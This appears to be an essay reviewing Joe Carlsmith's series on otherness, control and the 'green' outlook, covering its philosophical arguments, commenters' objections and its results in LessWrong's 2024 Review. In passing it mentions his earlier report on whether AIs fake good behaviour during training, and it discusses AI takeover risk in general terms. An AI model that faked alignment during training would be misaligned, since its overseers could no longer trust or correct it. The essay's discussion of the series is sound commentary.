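The idea of someone casually cutting down a giant redwood for timber repels Carlsmith, and moral rules don't seem to account for his reaction. The forest might contain the ingredients of a vaccine, but he isn't thinking about vaccines when he looks up at the tree. Other people love redwoods, but that doesn't explain why they do. Animals depend on the forest, but wild animals also suffer, and he doesn't have to work out whether their lives are good on balance before he objects to cutting down the tree. He doesn't think the tree is conscious, and saying that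 it has rights seems strained to him. He is left with a sense that the tree has dignity and that you can't do whatever you want with it.

He admits that this feeling might not survive reflection, because it depends on a tree's size and age, which look like arbitrary things to care about. In the comments on *On green*, a reader who identified as blue offered a simpler explanation: redwoods are rare and hard to replace, so nobody should destroy one without a good reason. If they were the most common plant on earth, people would cut down a few hundred to make room for a supermarket. Rarity is probably enough to justify protecting redwoods, but it fits less well with Carlsmith's remark that he could feel the same about many living things that people treat as much less sacred.

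His other main example is a billions-of-years-old emissary from an alien civilisation, who has fought in interstellar wars and understands reality far better than any human. Carlsmith would fear it and think about what he owed it morally, but he would also want to approach it with humility. If an agent is only a set of goals plus the power to achieve them, then after accounting for its power and rights, the only question left is how closely its goals resemble yours. This view makes you the judge from the start and leaves out what the emissary might think of you or teach you. Carlsmith compares humans in this position to children among adults, where a sensible child listens but doesn't trust everyone, because some adults may be abusive.

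One reader with a green outlook thought fear was the wrong response. This reader would feel blessed to meet the emissary and would accept being killed if the emissary decided to do so, since fear wouldn't prevent it. Timothy Treadwell had a similar attitude to bears. Carlsmith's version is better because he keeps the fear, but he can't say exactly what the respect consists of once he has set aside caution and morality.

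He comes closer when he questions whether your values are entirely inside you. Someone who cares about their family's traditions may not yet know everything those traditions contain, so they have to look outside themselves to find out what they value. A commenter pointed out that we already accept this about beliefs. You believe you are sitting at a desk mostly because there is a desk, and your sense of which friendships are good may likewise come largely from the friendships. This makes respect for the past easier to understand, but it doesn't mean we should always defer to the past, because you may look at a tradition closely and find that it is cruel.

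### Can anyone read values off Nature?

Carlsmith discusses the idea he doubts most, taking guidance from whatever already exists, in an appendix. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought there was some reason to keep All Souls College, Oxford, even if you could replace it with something better, because it is valuable and already there. When Sudan, the last male northern white rhino, died in 2018, the people who wept for him weren't mourning all the species that might have existed and never did. Many people also think killing is worse than letting die, which gives a special status to whatever would happen if you did nothing.

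Such attachments are hard to fit into the single consistent ranking of possible worlds that Yudkowsky expects a rational agent to have. Philosophers who try to give existing people priority over possible ones soon run into circular rankings, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can always avoid this, and he asks whether we should want to judge every possible world from outside at all.

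Even so, Carlsmith gives these attachments limited weight. He thinks that if you really can replace something valuable with something better, you often should, after accounting for the downsides of the change and people's feelings about the old thing. You also can't learn what to keep by looking at Nature. Some ants raid other colonies and raise the captured young as labourers, so anyone who copied Nature could defend slavery. The deeper problem is that advice to follow Nature rules nothing out, because everything people do is natural in the widest sense, including felling the redwood.

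Carlsmith does have one reply to deep atheists who accuse green of confusing what is with what ought to be. He points out that they trust their own hearts, which evolution produced and which are as much a part of Nature as a forest is. This is fair, and it means that nobody can dismiss green merely by pointing to the gap between "is" and "ought". But looking to a forest for guidance is optional in a way that relying on your own values is not, since you can't choose anything without them.

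### Enjoying what you don't control

Carlsmith argues that people often enjoy not being in control. Surfers and dancers enjoy responding to a wave or a partner. A conversation would be dull if you had written both sides of it, and there would be nothing to be curious about if you had arranged everything yourself. He therefore sees green as more than resignation. Someone who thinks mainly about power may still hear green remarks about death as advice not to attempt the impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine.

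Carlsmith retells the story of a God who had complete control and gave it up, because love requires someone else. He doesn't think this excuses God for allowing evil, since a God who made everything could have made creatures that were both free and good. But he finds it interesting that the God in the story had the control that deep atheists seem to want and chose to give it up. If superintelligence allowed people to design their lovers and tame every wilderness, they might miss what they had lost. Carlsmith still expects a good future to be far better than the present. He likes to imagine it as a garden, where people plant and weed and then see what grows.

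This seems the most secure part of his case for green, because it requires only that people value surprise and company, which most plainly do, and not that Nature have any authority. One commenter on *On green* went further and described green as the idea that you don't have to strive for anything. Another replied that only someone who wasn't starving or running from a tiger could say that. A third answered, rightly it seems, that no colour is enough to survive on by itself, and that an animal that needs to strive will draw on the other colours.

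### What attunement is

Carlsmith finds caution about ignorance the most convincing explanation of green. People who want to redesign an ecosystem so that fewer animals suffer may not know what they are doing. G. K. Chesterton similarly advised against removing a fence until you know why somebody put it there. If green were only this kind of caution, though, we would need less of it as superintelligence supplied the missing knowledge. In *On attunement*, Carlsmith describes a kind of learning that he doesn't think more facts can replace.

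Carlsmith defines attunement roughly as "a kind of meaning-laden receptivity to the world". You stop attending to yourself, and something outside you seems new and important. One example is the novelist Zadie Smith, who hated Joni Mitchell's singing for much of her life. One day, after hearing it in the car, she stopped at Tintern Abbey, a ruined church in Wales, and found herself humming as she looked at the hills. Afterwards Mitchell's songs could make her cry uncontrollably. Smith doesn't report learning anything new about the music. Carlsmith says that in attunement, facts you already knew often seem to matter suddenly.

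Attunement doesn't feel like an ordinary desire either. Hunger, lust and fear are much more common and can be more intense, yet Carlsmith gives the rarer experiences of attunement far more influence over what he does with his life. They matter to his argument because rationality, as Yudkowsky understands it, is about how to get what you want. It offers little guidance on what to want for its own sake, beyond getting your facts right and consulting your desires. Carlsmith asks which desires to consult, since people have many and don't always trust the strongest. He suspects that attunement is ultimately some combination of knowledge and desire, but he doesn't think anyone should wait for a theory of it before relying on it.

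Carlsmith doesn't fully explain how to tell attunement from an acquired taste. Smith believes that she was once deaf to something and can now hear it, but she would probably feel just as sure if she had merely acquired a taste, and someone who had joined a cult might describe the experience in the same way. Carlsmith's reply to Hanson, that being glad of your values proves little, applies here too. He does say that knowledge can correct attunement, and that attunement without knowledge isn't the real thing. That would help against a cult only if the cult told lies.

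A friend of Carlsmith's who leans towards moral realism worries that people who see themselves as machines for pursuing arbitrary preferences may build AIs, and shape later humans, on the same pattern. If there is something to discover about how to live, nobody will then be looking for it. Carlsmith is less confident of realism, but he thinks anti-realists should share the worry, because people value attunement whatever the truth about morality is. He would rather have a civilisation that kept adjusting its values gradually than programmers who worked out the right values and then carried them out. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects the human story to remain mainly one of people living recognisable lives and changing slowly.

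### Love without trust

After praising yin at length, Carlsmith (2024) speaks in favor of yang in *Loving a world you don't trust*. He admires black for its seriousness, meaning that it cares enough about a result to be honest about whether it is getting it. He argues that some things, such as smallpox, are just bad and that we should get rid of them, whereas people with a green outlook often want to make room for darkness and learn from it. He praises a scene in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel in which Harry destroys a dementor, a creature he comes to see as the shadow of death. Other wizards keep dementors away by thinking about something happy, but Harry looks straight at one and thinks of a future in which people have ended death.

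Carlsmith also defends what he calls "humanism", though he doesn't restrict it to humans. He pictures people around a campfire in an indifferent universe, taking responsibility for themselves and for keeping the fire going. One of his favourite examples is Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*. Prior Walter, who has AIDS in the 1980s, visits heaven, where the angels try to convince him that death would be a mercy. He asks for more life instead, and returns to earth still ill.

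You can be a humanist in this sense without trusting the universe at all. Carlsmith separates how far you can rely on something from how you feel about it. You love your five-year-old son, though you wouldn't let him manage your money. A mountain can be beautiful even if it would probably kill you. Two people can agree about how dangerous the universe is and still respond differently. The horror writer H. P. Lovecraft looked at it with dread, and the astronomer Carl Sagan with wonder. Carlsmith sides with Sagan. He also describes a position between the two, held by people who feel little about the universe and would rather enjoy everyday pleasures like tea.

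Carlsmith describes several ways to love something without ignoring its faults. Following the psychologist Erich Fromm, he contrasts love that depends on a child meeting a standard with love that remains when the child falls short, and he notes that both kinds of parent can make the same predictions about the child. Chesterton thought we owe the world loyalty, as we would a family fortress, and that its misery is a reason not to leave. In Kushner's play, a nurse asks a man who hates the lawyer Roy Cohn to say the Jewish prayer for the dead over his body. The ghost of a woman Cohn helped send to the electric chair supplies the words, and both finish by calling him a son of a bitch, having forgiven him without changing their opinion of him. Carlsmith finds Nature easier to forgive than people, because it doesn't know what it is doing.

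Carlsmith sets limits on this attitude. He thinks we should destroy a hell rather than love it, and he notes that even people who call everything holy tend to revere stars and music more than parasites. He also thinks we don't yet know how much good the universe contains, and that the answer depends partly on what we do.

Carlsmith is right to distinguish trust from love, since someone can revere the world without forgetting that it is dangerous. But he can't point to any mistake made by someone who knows the same facts and feels no reverence.

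### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, is such a person. In a review of *On green*, he says it is one of the LessWrong essays he thinks of most often, usually when he recognises something he dislikes as green. When he reread it, he wondered whether Carlsmith was describing companionate love, the warm attachment people feel towards their families, which researchers associate with the hormone oxytocin. Some people say they feel a "deep connection" to all humanity, and a few say the same about animals or the whole universe. Wentworth believes he is probably genetically unable to feel this kind of love, which would explain why green doesn't appeal to him.

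He then asks whether he has any reason to become greener anyway. One possible reason is that people who feel companionate love judge more accurately how far to trust the world, and he is too suspicious. He rejects this because he thinks human brains are fairly good at working out what is useful for a goal. It would be strange if they failed on exactly the subjects that oxytocin affects and the hormone then happened to correct the error. He finds it more likely that babies and families aren't very useful for a person's other goals, so evolution made people want them for their own sake, and the feeling spread to trees and the universe by accident. On this view, some people value green in itself. Wentworth doesn't argue with them about that, but he doubts that green is useful to anyone who doesn't already value it.

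The link with oxytocin looks weak. One commenter feels companionate love so readily that, at about four, they insisted on throwing frozen peas out of the window to give them a chance to grow. Yet their reaction to the essay was also "Screw Green." Another, who rated their own capacity for such love as around average or a little below, disliked green too, and said it felt more like treating real life as a story. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that green involves more than affection. Wentworth's argument about usefulness doesn't depend on the hormone, though, and several people answered it directly.

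One commenter replied that green habits are useful because people have limited minds and live among other minds. People with these habits are more likely to leave Chesterton's fences standing, less likely to cause a disaster by acting alone on a mistaken judgement, and easier for others to trust. The commenter thought the habits worth having even where you can't see how they help, because sometimes they will help for reasons you haven't noticed. But they conceded that the habits would matter much less to an agent in a universe with no other minds.

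Another commenter gave examples from his own life. As a child he panicked in the water until he learned to relax and float, and a chapter on mathematical logic that he couldn't understand made sense after a night's sleep. He also argued that people find security flaws in software through patient curiosity about one particular system, since the flaws come from that system's peculiarities. He cited central planning and China's campaign to exterminate sparrows as disasters caused by too little green.

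The counter-reply was that such disasters show a lack of skill, and that people often try a hopeless method, fail, and then announce that the problem is beyond human understanding. Someone answered that we may never have enough skill for politics or relationships, because even superintelligent people would form relationships as complicated as they could handle.

Wentworth's critics are right that he moves too quickly. A person can reason well in general and still be bad at noticing what they have left out, and a habit of restraint may then work better than a fresh calculation each time. Even if the failures come from a lack of skill, people need such a habit until they gain the skill. But the examples mostly support caution, which is the part of green that Carlsmith says blue can already explain. An ecologist who felt nothing for sparrows could have warned against killing them. Nobody in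 the thread counted how often green habits did harm, for example by keeping people from a useful technology, so the size of the practical benefit is unknown.

Wentworth's conclusion is less damaging to Carlsmith than it sounds. Carlsmith's best argument for green is that people enjoy a world they don't fully control, which is already a claim about what they value for its own sake. If they do value such a world, anyone who accepts Carlsmith's ethic of living alongside people with different values has a reason to leave room for it, even someone who feels nothing in front of a redwood.

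## How did readers and LessWrong's 2024 Review judge the series?

Carlsmith published the essays on his own website and on LessWrong. *On green* has the series' highest score on LessWrong, with 337 points of karma (the total of readers' votes) and 47 comments as of 14 June 2026, according to GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. *Gentleness and the artificial Other* had 322 points and 34 comments. Those scores ranked them 25th and 29th among the posts of 2024, and no other part of the series was in the top fifty. The counts leave out people who read the essays on Carlsmith's website or listened to his recordings. They also include votes cast after the 2024 Review drew attention to the series, so they don't reflect only first reactions.

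A reader's *1-page outline of Carlsmith's otherness and control series* appeared on 24 April 2024, when nine of the ten essays were out. The reader said it had taken five to fifteen hours more than just listening to the essays. The outline starts with two questions: how should we behave towards future beings, and how should we expect AIs to behave towards us? The reader found five possible answers to the first question in the essays. We could trust that the universe or the AIs will be good, accept that all future beings will be alien to us and stop worrying, rely on moral ideas such as niceness, seize power over the future, or adopt a different attitude based on growth, harmony and attunement. The reader thought that Carlsmith kept pointing at this last answer, and that we lack good concepts for it. They thought people who can't see it will probably treat an AI as a tool while it is weak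 and a competitor once it is strong. They also worried that expecting conflict makes it slightly more likely.

The reader had changed the order of the ideas, explaining that the series wasn't very coherent and implied more interesting points than it made. The series was unfinished at the time, and Carlsmith's own conclusions came two months later in *Loving a world you don't trust*. But he conceded much the same criticism in his Stanford lecture.

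The essays also reached people who don't read LessWrong. On 22 August 2024 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews researchers and heads of AI companies, released a conversation with Carlsmith and called the series "excellent". Patel's website now titles the episode *Joe Carlsmith — Preventing an AI takeover*, while the podcast app Metacast lists it under the series' name. For two and a half hours they discussed whether anyone can trust competition between powerful technologies, how to avoid ending up like Stalin while trying to control the future, and gentleness towards AIs. Six weeks later, Carlsmith gave the Stanford lecture to a class on AI alignment research. LessWrong also included *On green*, read by Carlsmith (2024), in its podcast of curated and popular posts.

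Carlsmith works at Anthropic, where he helps design Claude's character. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution, a long statement of how Claude should think and behave, and credited him with writing significant parts of it. By then, LessWrong's readers were deciding which posts from 2024 had lasting value.

### How the Review works

LessWrong calls its Annual Review "kind of like our site's peer review process", though the reviewers are readers who choose what to review. It takes place about a year after the posts appear, when the first excitement has faded. RobertM, a member of the site's team, asked *Are we full of bullshit?* in the post that opened the Review of 2024 on 1 December 2025. RobertM's reason was that LessWrong mostly discusses questions that no easily repeated experiment can settle, so it needs another way to find out whether popular ideas still make sense.

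Readers first nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and a post needs two positive votes to advance. They then spend about a month writing reviews. A post with no review can't enter the final vote, in which people rate each post's importance as an intellectual contribution.

Each voter has 500 points, and a vote of strength *n* uses *n*(*n* + 1)/2 of them. A vote of strength 1 therefore uses one point, strength 4 uses ten, and strength 9 uses 45, so 500 points are enough for fifty votes of strength 4 or eleven of strength 9. The series has eleven parts, including the introduction, so an admirer could give strength 9 to all of them and have five points left.

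The site then multiplies each vote by a number that depends on the voter's karma. Raemon, another member of the team, explained the system in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), and LessWrong used it again for 2024 posts. New users soon reach a multiplier of about six, most long-standing users have eight or nine, and a few have as much as fourteen. Raemon wanted to give more weight to people with a record of good judgement, but admitted that karma is a messy measure of it.

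The second Review was slightly smaller than the first by most counts:

| | Posts of 2023 | Posts of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| With a review and a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |
| People who voted | 408 | 363 |

### Six of the top fifty

LessWrong published the results of its 2024 Review on 7 February 2026. Carlsmith took first place and had six posts in the top fifty. LessWrong's list of winners begins with *On green* and also includes *Deep atheism and AI risk*, *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, *An even deeper atheism*, *On attunement* and the introduction. More than half of the series made the top fifty, compared with about a quarter of the 196 posts that had a review and a positive total.

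Carlsmith was already familiar to these voters. In the previous year's results, his report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour during training and his essay on predictable changes of mind about AI risk were numbers 27 and 28 (counting from zero). The new series also did well early. In a count of nomination votes from around the New Year, his posts ranked 2nd, 9th, 14th, 20th and 42nd, so he had most of his support before the written discussion ended. In mid-January the organisers extended that discussion because they thought the leading posts needed more thorough evaluation. They especially asked for critical reviews of the top fifteen, which then included three of Carlsmith's posts.

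One defender of the Review suggested comparing posts' karma with their Review results to find those that were popular but not endorsed. Carlsmith's series shows the opposite pattern, with better results in the Review than in karma. *On green* was only 25th by karma, and four of the six winning parts weren't among the fifty posts with the most karma. Readers may have thought more of the essays after a year or two. A fairly small group who liked them very much may also have lifted their results, since the Review lets voters spend most of their points on a few favourites.

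The parts that missed the top fifty were *When "yang" goes wrong*, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, *Being nicer than Clippy*, *On the abolition of man* and *Loving a world you don't trust*. *Being nicer than Clippy* is a surprising omission because it has Carlsmith's fullest account of how to live with agents who want different things. A commenter on the one-page outline had named the first, sixth and seventh essays as the best, but the sixth and seventh both missed the top fifty. Essays that describe an outlook generally did better than those that work out what to do about it. The clearest exception is *An even deeper atheism*, which is mostly an argument.

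### What the reviewers said

Two people besides John Wentworth reviewed Carlsmith's *On green*, and they disagreed about whether it had achieved anything. One praised it for revealing a blind spot in much of the thinking about AI risk, and said Yudkowsky was far from the worst offender. According to this reviewer, people who think about superintelligence, the reviewer included, tend to shut out some deep intuitions because they are hard to turn into forceful arguments. The reviewer still couldn't easily say what the intuitions were, but could now tell people that something green was missing.

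Other reviews that LessWrong collected praise the series for similar reasons. One reviewer, apparently discussing *On attunement*, credited Carlsmith with creating a short name for something subtle, but had forgotten almost all the details after two years. Another expected to keep thinking in terms of green and black for a long time, but doubted an assumption about influencing the future that Carlsmith shares with C. S. Lewis.

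These readers remembered the series' vocabulary longer than its arguments. That counts in the series' favour, because it is hard to discuss something without a word for it, but a word can catch on before anyone has shown that it refers to one thing. Posts with memorable terms probably do well in the Review, because those terms are easy to pass on. RobertM told reviewers that a review is especially useful if it reports how many people they sent the post to and what it helped those people understand.

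Some reviewers singled out specific ideas. One was still glad, two years later, that Carlsmith had plainly stated the argument for fearing powerful humans much as one would fear a paperclipper. A review that seems to be about *Deep atheism and AI risk* says the essay explained something implicit in Yudkowsky's early writings. The reviewer had found Yudkowsky's worldview hard to judge because they had never managed to identify it.

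The second reviewer of *On green* was frustrated that its metaphors never led to a point. After noticing that the review had become prominent on the site, the reviewer reread the essay to make sure the criticism was fair, and then the entire series in case the point came elsewhere. They concluded that Carlsmith made some progress, but not much for a work of nearly book length. They called the writing exquisite and recommended the series as an alternative to about six hours of other entertainment. But they doubted that green was coherent enough to deserve a single name, and wondered why people had voted for the series at all if they already believed what it said. The reviewer considered it "a non-rationalist explication of the standard rationalist philosophy" and thought Carlsmith ended up roughly where Yudkowsky and most rationalists already were.

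The critic is right that Carlsmith shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook. But the critic summarizes the series roughly as advice to respect what you don't understand and to love nature without trusting it. That leaves out Carlsmith's disagreements with Yudkowsky about restraint in AIs and about sharing power with them.

Carlsmith says in the introduction that he hopes to help people see more clearly the abstractions underneath certain discussions of AI risk, and to see as a whole a story about AI that Yudkowsky's writings often express. He was not mainly trying to refute Yudkowsky, and judged by his stated aim, he succeeded with the reader who finally understood deep atheism. The critic has a stronger complaint about Carlsmith's hope that each essay could be read fairly well on its own. Near the end of *On green*, Carlsmith says that the part of green he cares about most is close to knowledge,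 but he leaves it for the next essay, so someone who reads only the winning post misses it.

The critic also thinks that these questions can wait and that technical work is more urgent for now. They expect developers to aim first for AIs that do what their operators intend and then, if people survive the dangerous period, to think at length about what the future should be like. This is a reasonable way for one researcher to choose what to work on. But an obedient AI gives its operators a great deal of power, and before that long period of thought begins, someone has to decide who the operators are and what they may do. The series is partly about these decisions.

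The reviewer of the introduction was much more enthusiastic. They had voted for every part of the series, had read many of the essays several times, and thought Carlsmith unusually good at understanding both sides of a debate. They tended to agree with his explicit arguments. But they thought he also hinted, and other readers had taken him to mean, that niceness and respect for boundaries could be the basis of a concrete response to the danger from superintelligence. The reviewer disagreed, saying that this would be nice, "but no such viable plan exists".

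Carlsmith can fairly answer that he never offered one, since he warned readers not to confuse his philosophy with the technical problem. Still, the reviewer had some basis for seeing the hint. Carlsmith hopes for AIs that cooperate with humans and accept correction, but he has no method for building them, so the essays don't explain how to make a superintelligence safe. According to LessWrong's summary of *On green*, green offers something AI safety needs, though Carlsmith is more cautious in the essay itself.

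### What the vote is evidence of

The result is good evidence that a few hundred committed LessWrong users thought highly of the series. The voters chose to take part, and only 135 of the 363 cast six or more votes. Readers who gave up after the second essay probably had less to say about the rest than readers who enjoyed all ten. Voters also rated a post's importance, and someone can consider a post important without agreeing with it.

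So the vote can't settle whether the arguments are sound, for example whether human values would converge on reflection or whether a sense of what matters is more than an acquired taste. One commenter on RobertM's announcement thought the Review was badly designed for exposing mistakes, because it looks for the best posts and doesn't try to show that popular ones are false. They proposed a separate search for posts that people had loved but that turned out to be wrong or hopelessly confused. Another commenter pointed out that the rules discourage critics from going first, because a hostile review is enough to get a previously unreviewed post into the final vote.

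The organisers' main remedy is to display critical reviews beside the winning posts if other users have given those reviews at least ten karma. This worked for *On green*, because the critic reread the whole series only after seeing how prominent the first short complaint had become. But by then the critic knew that the series had ranked high, so many people had probably voted before they could read the most thorough case against it.
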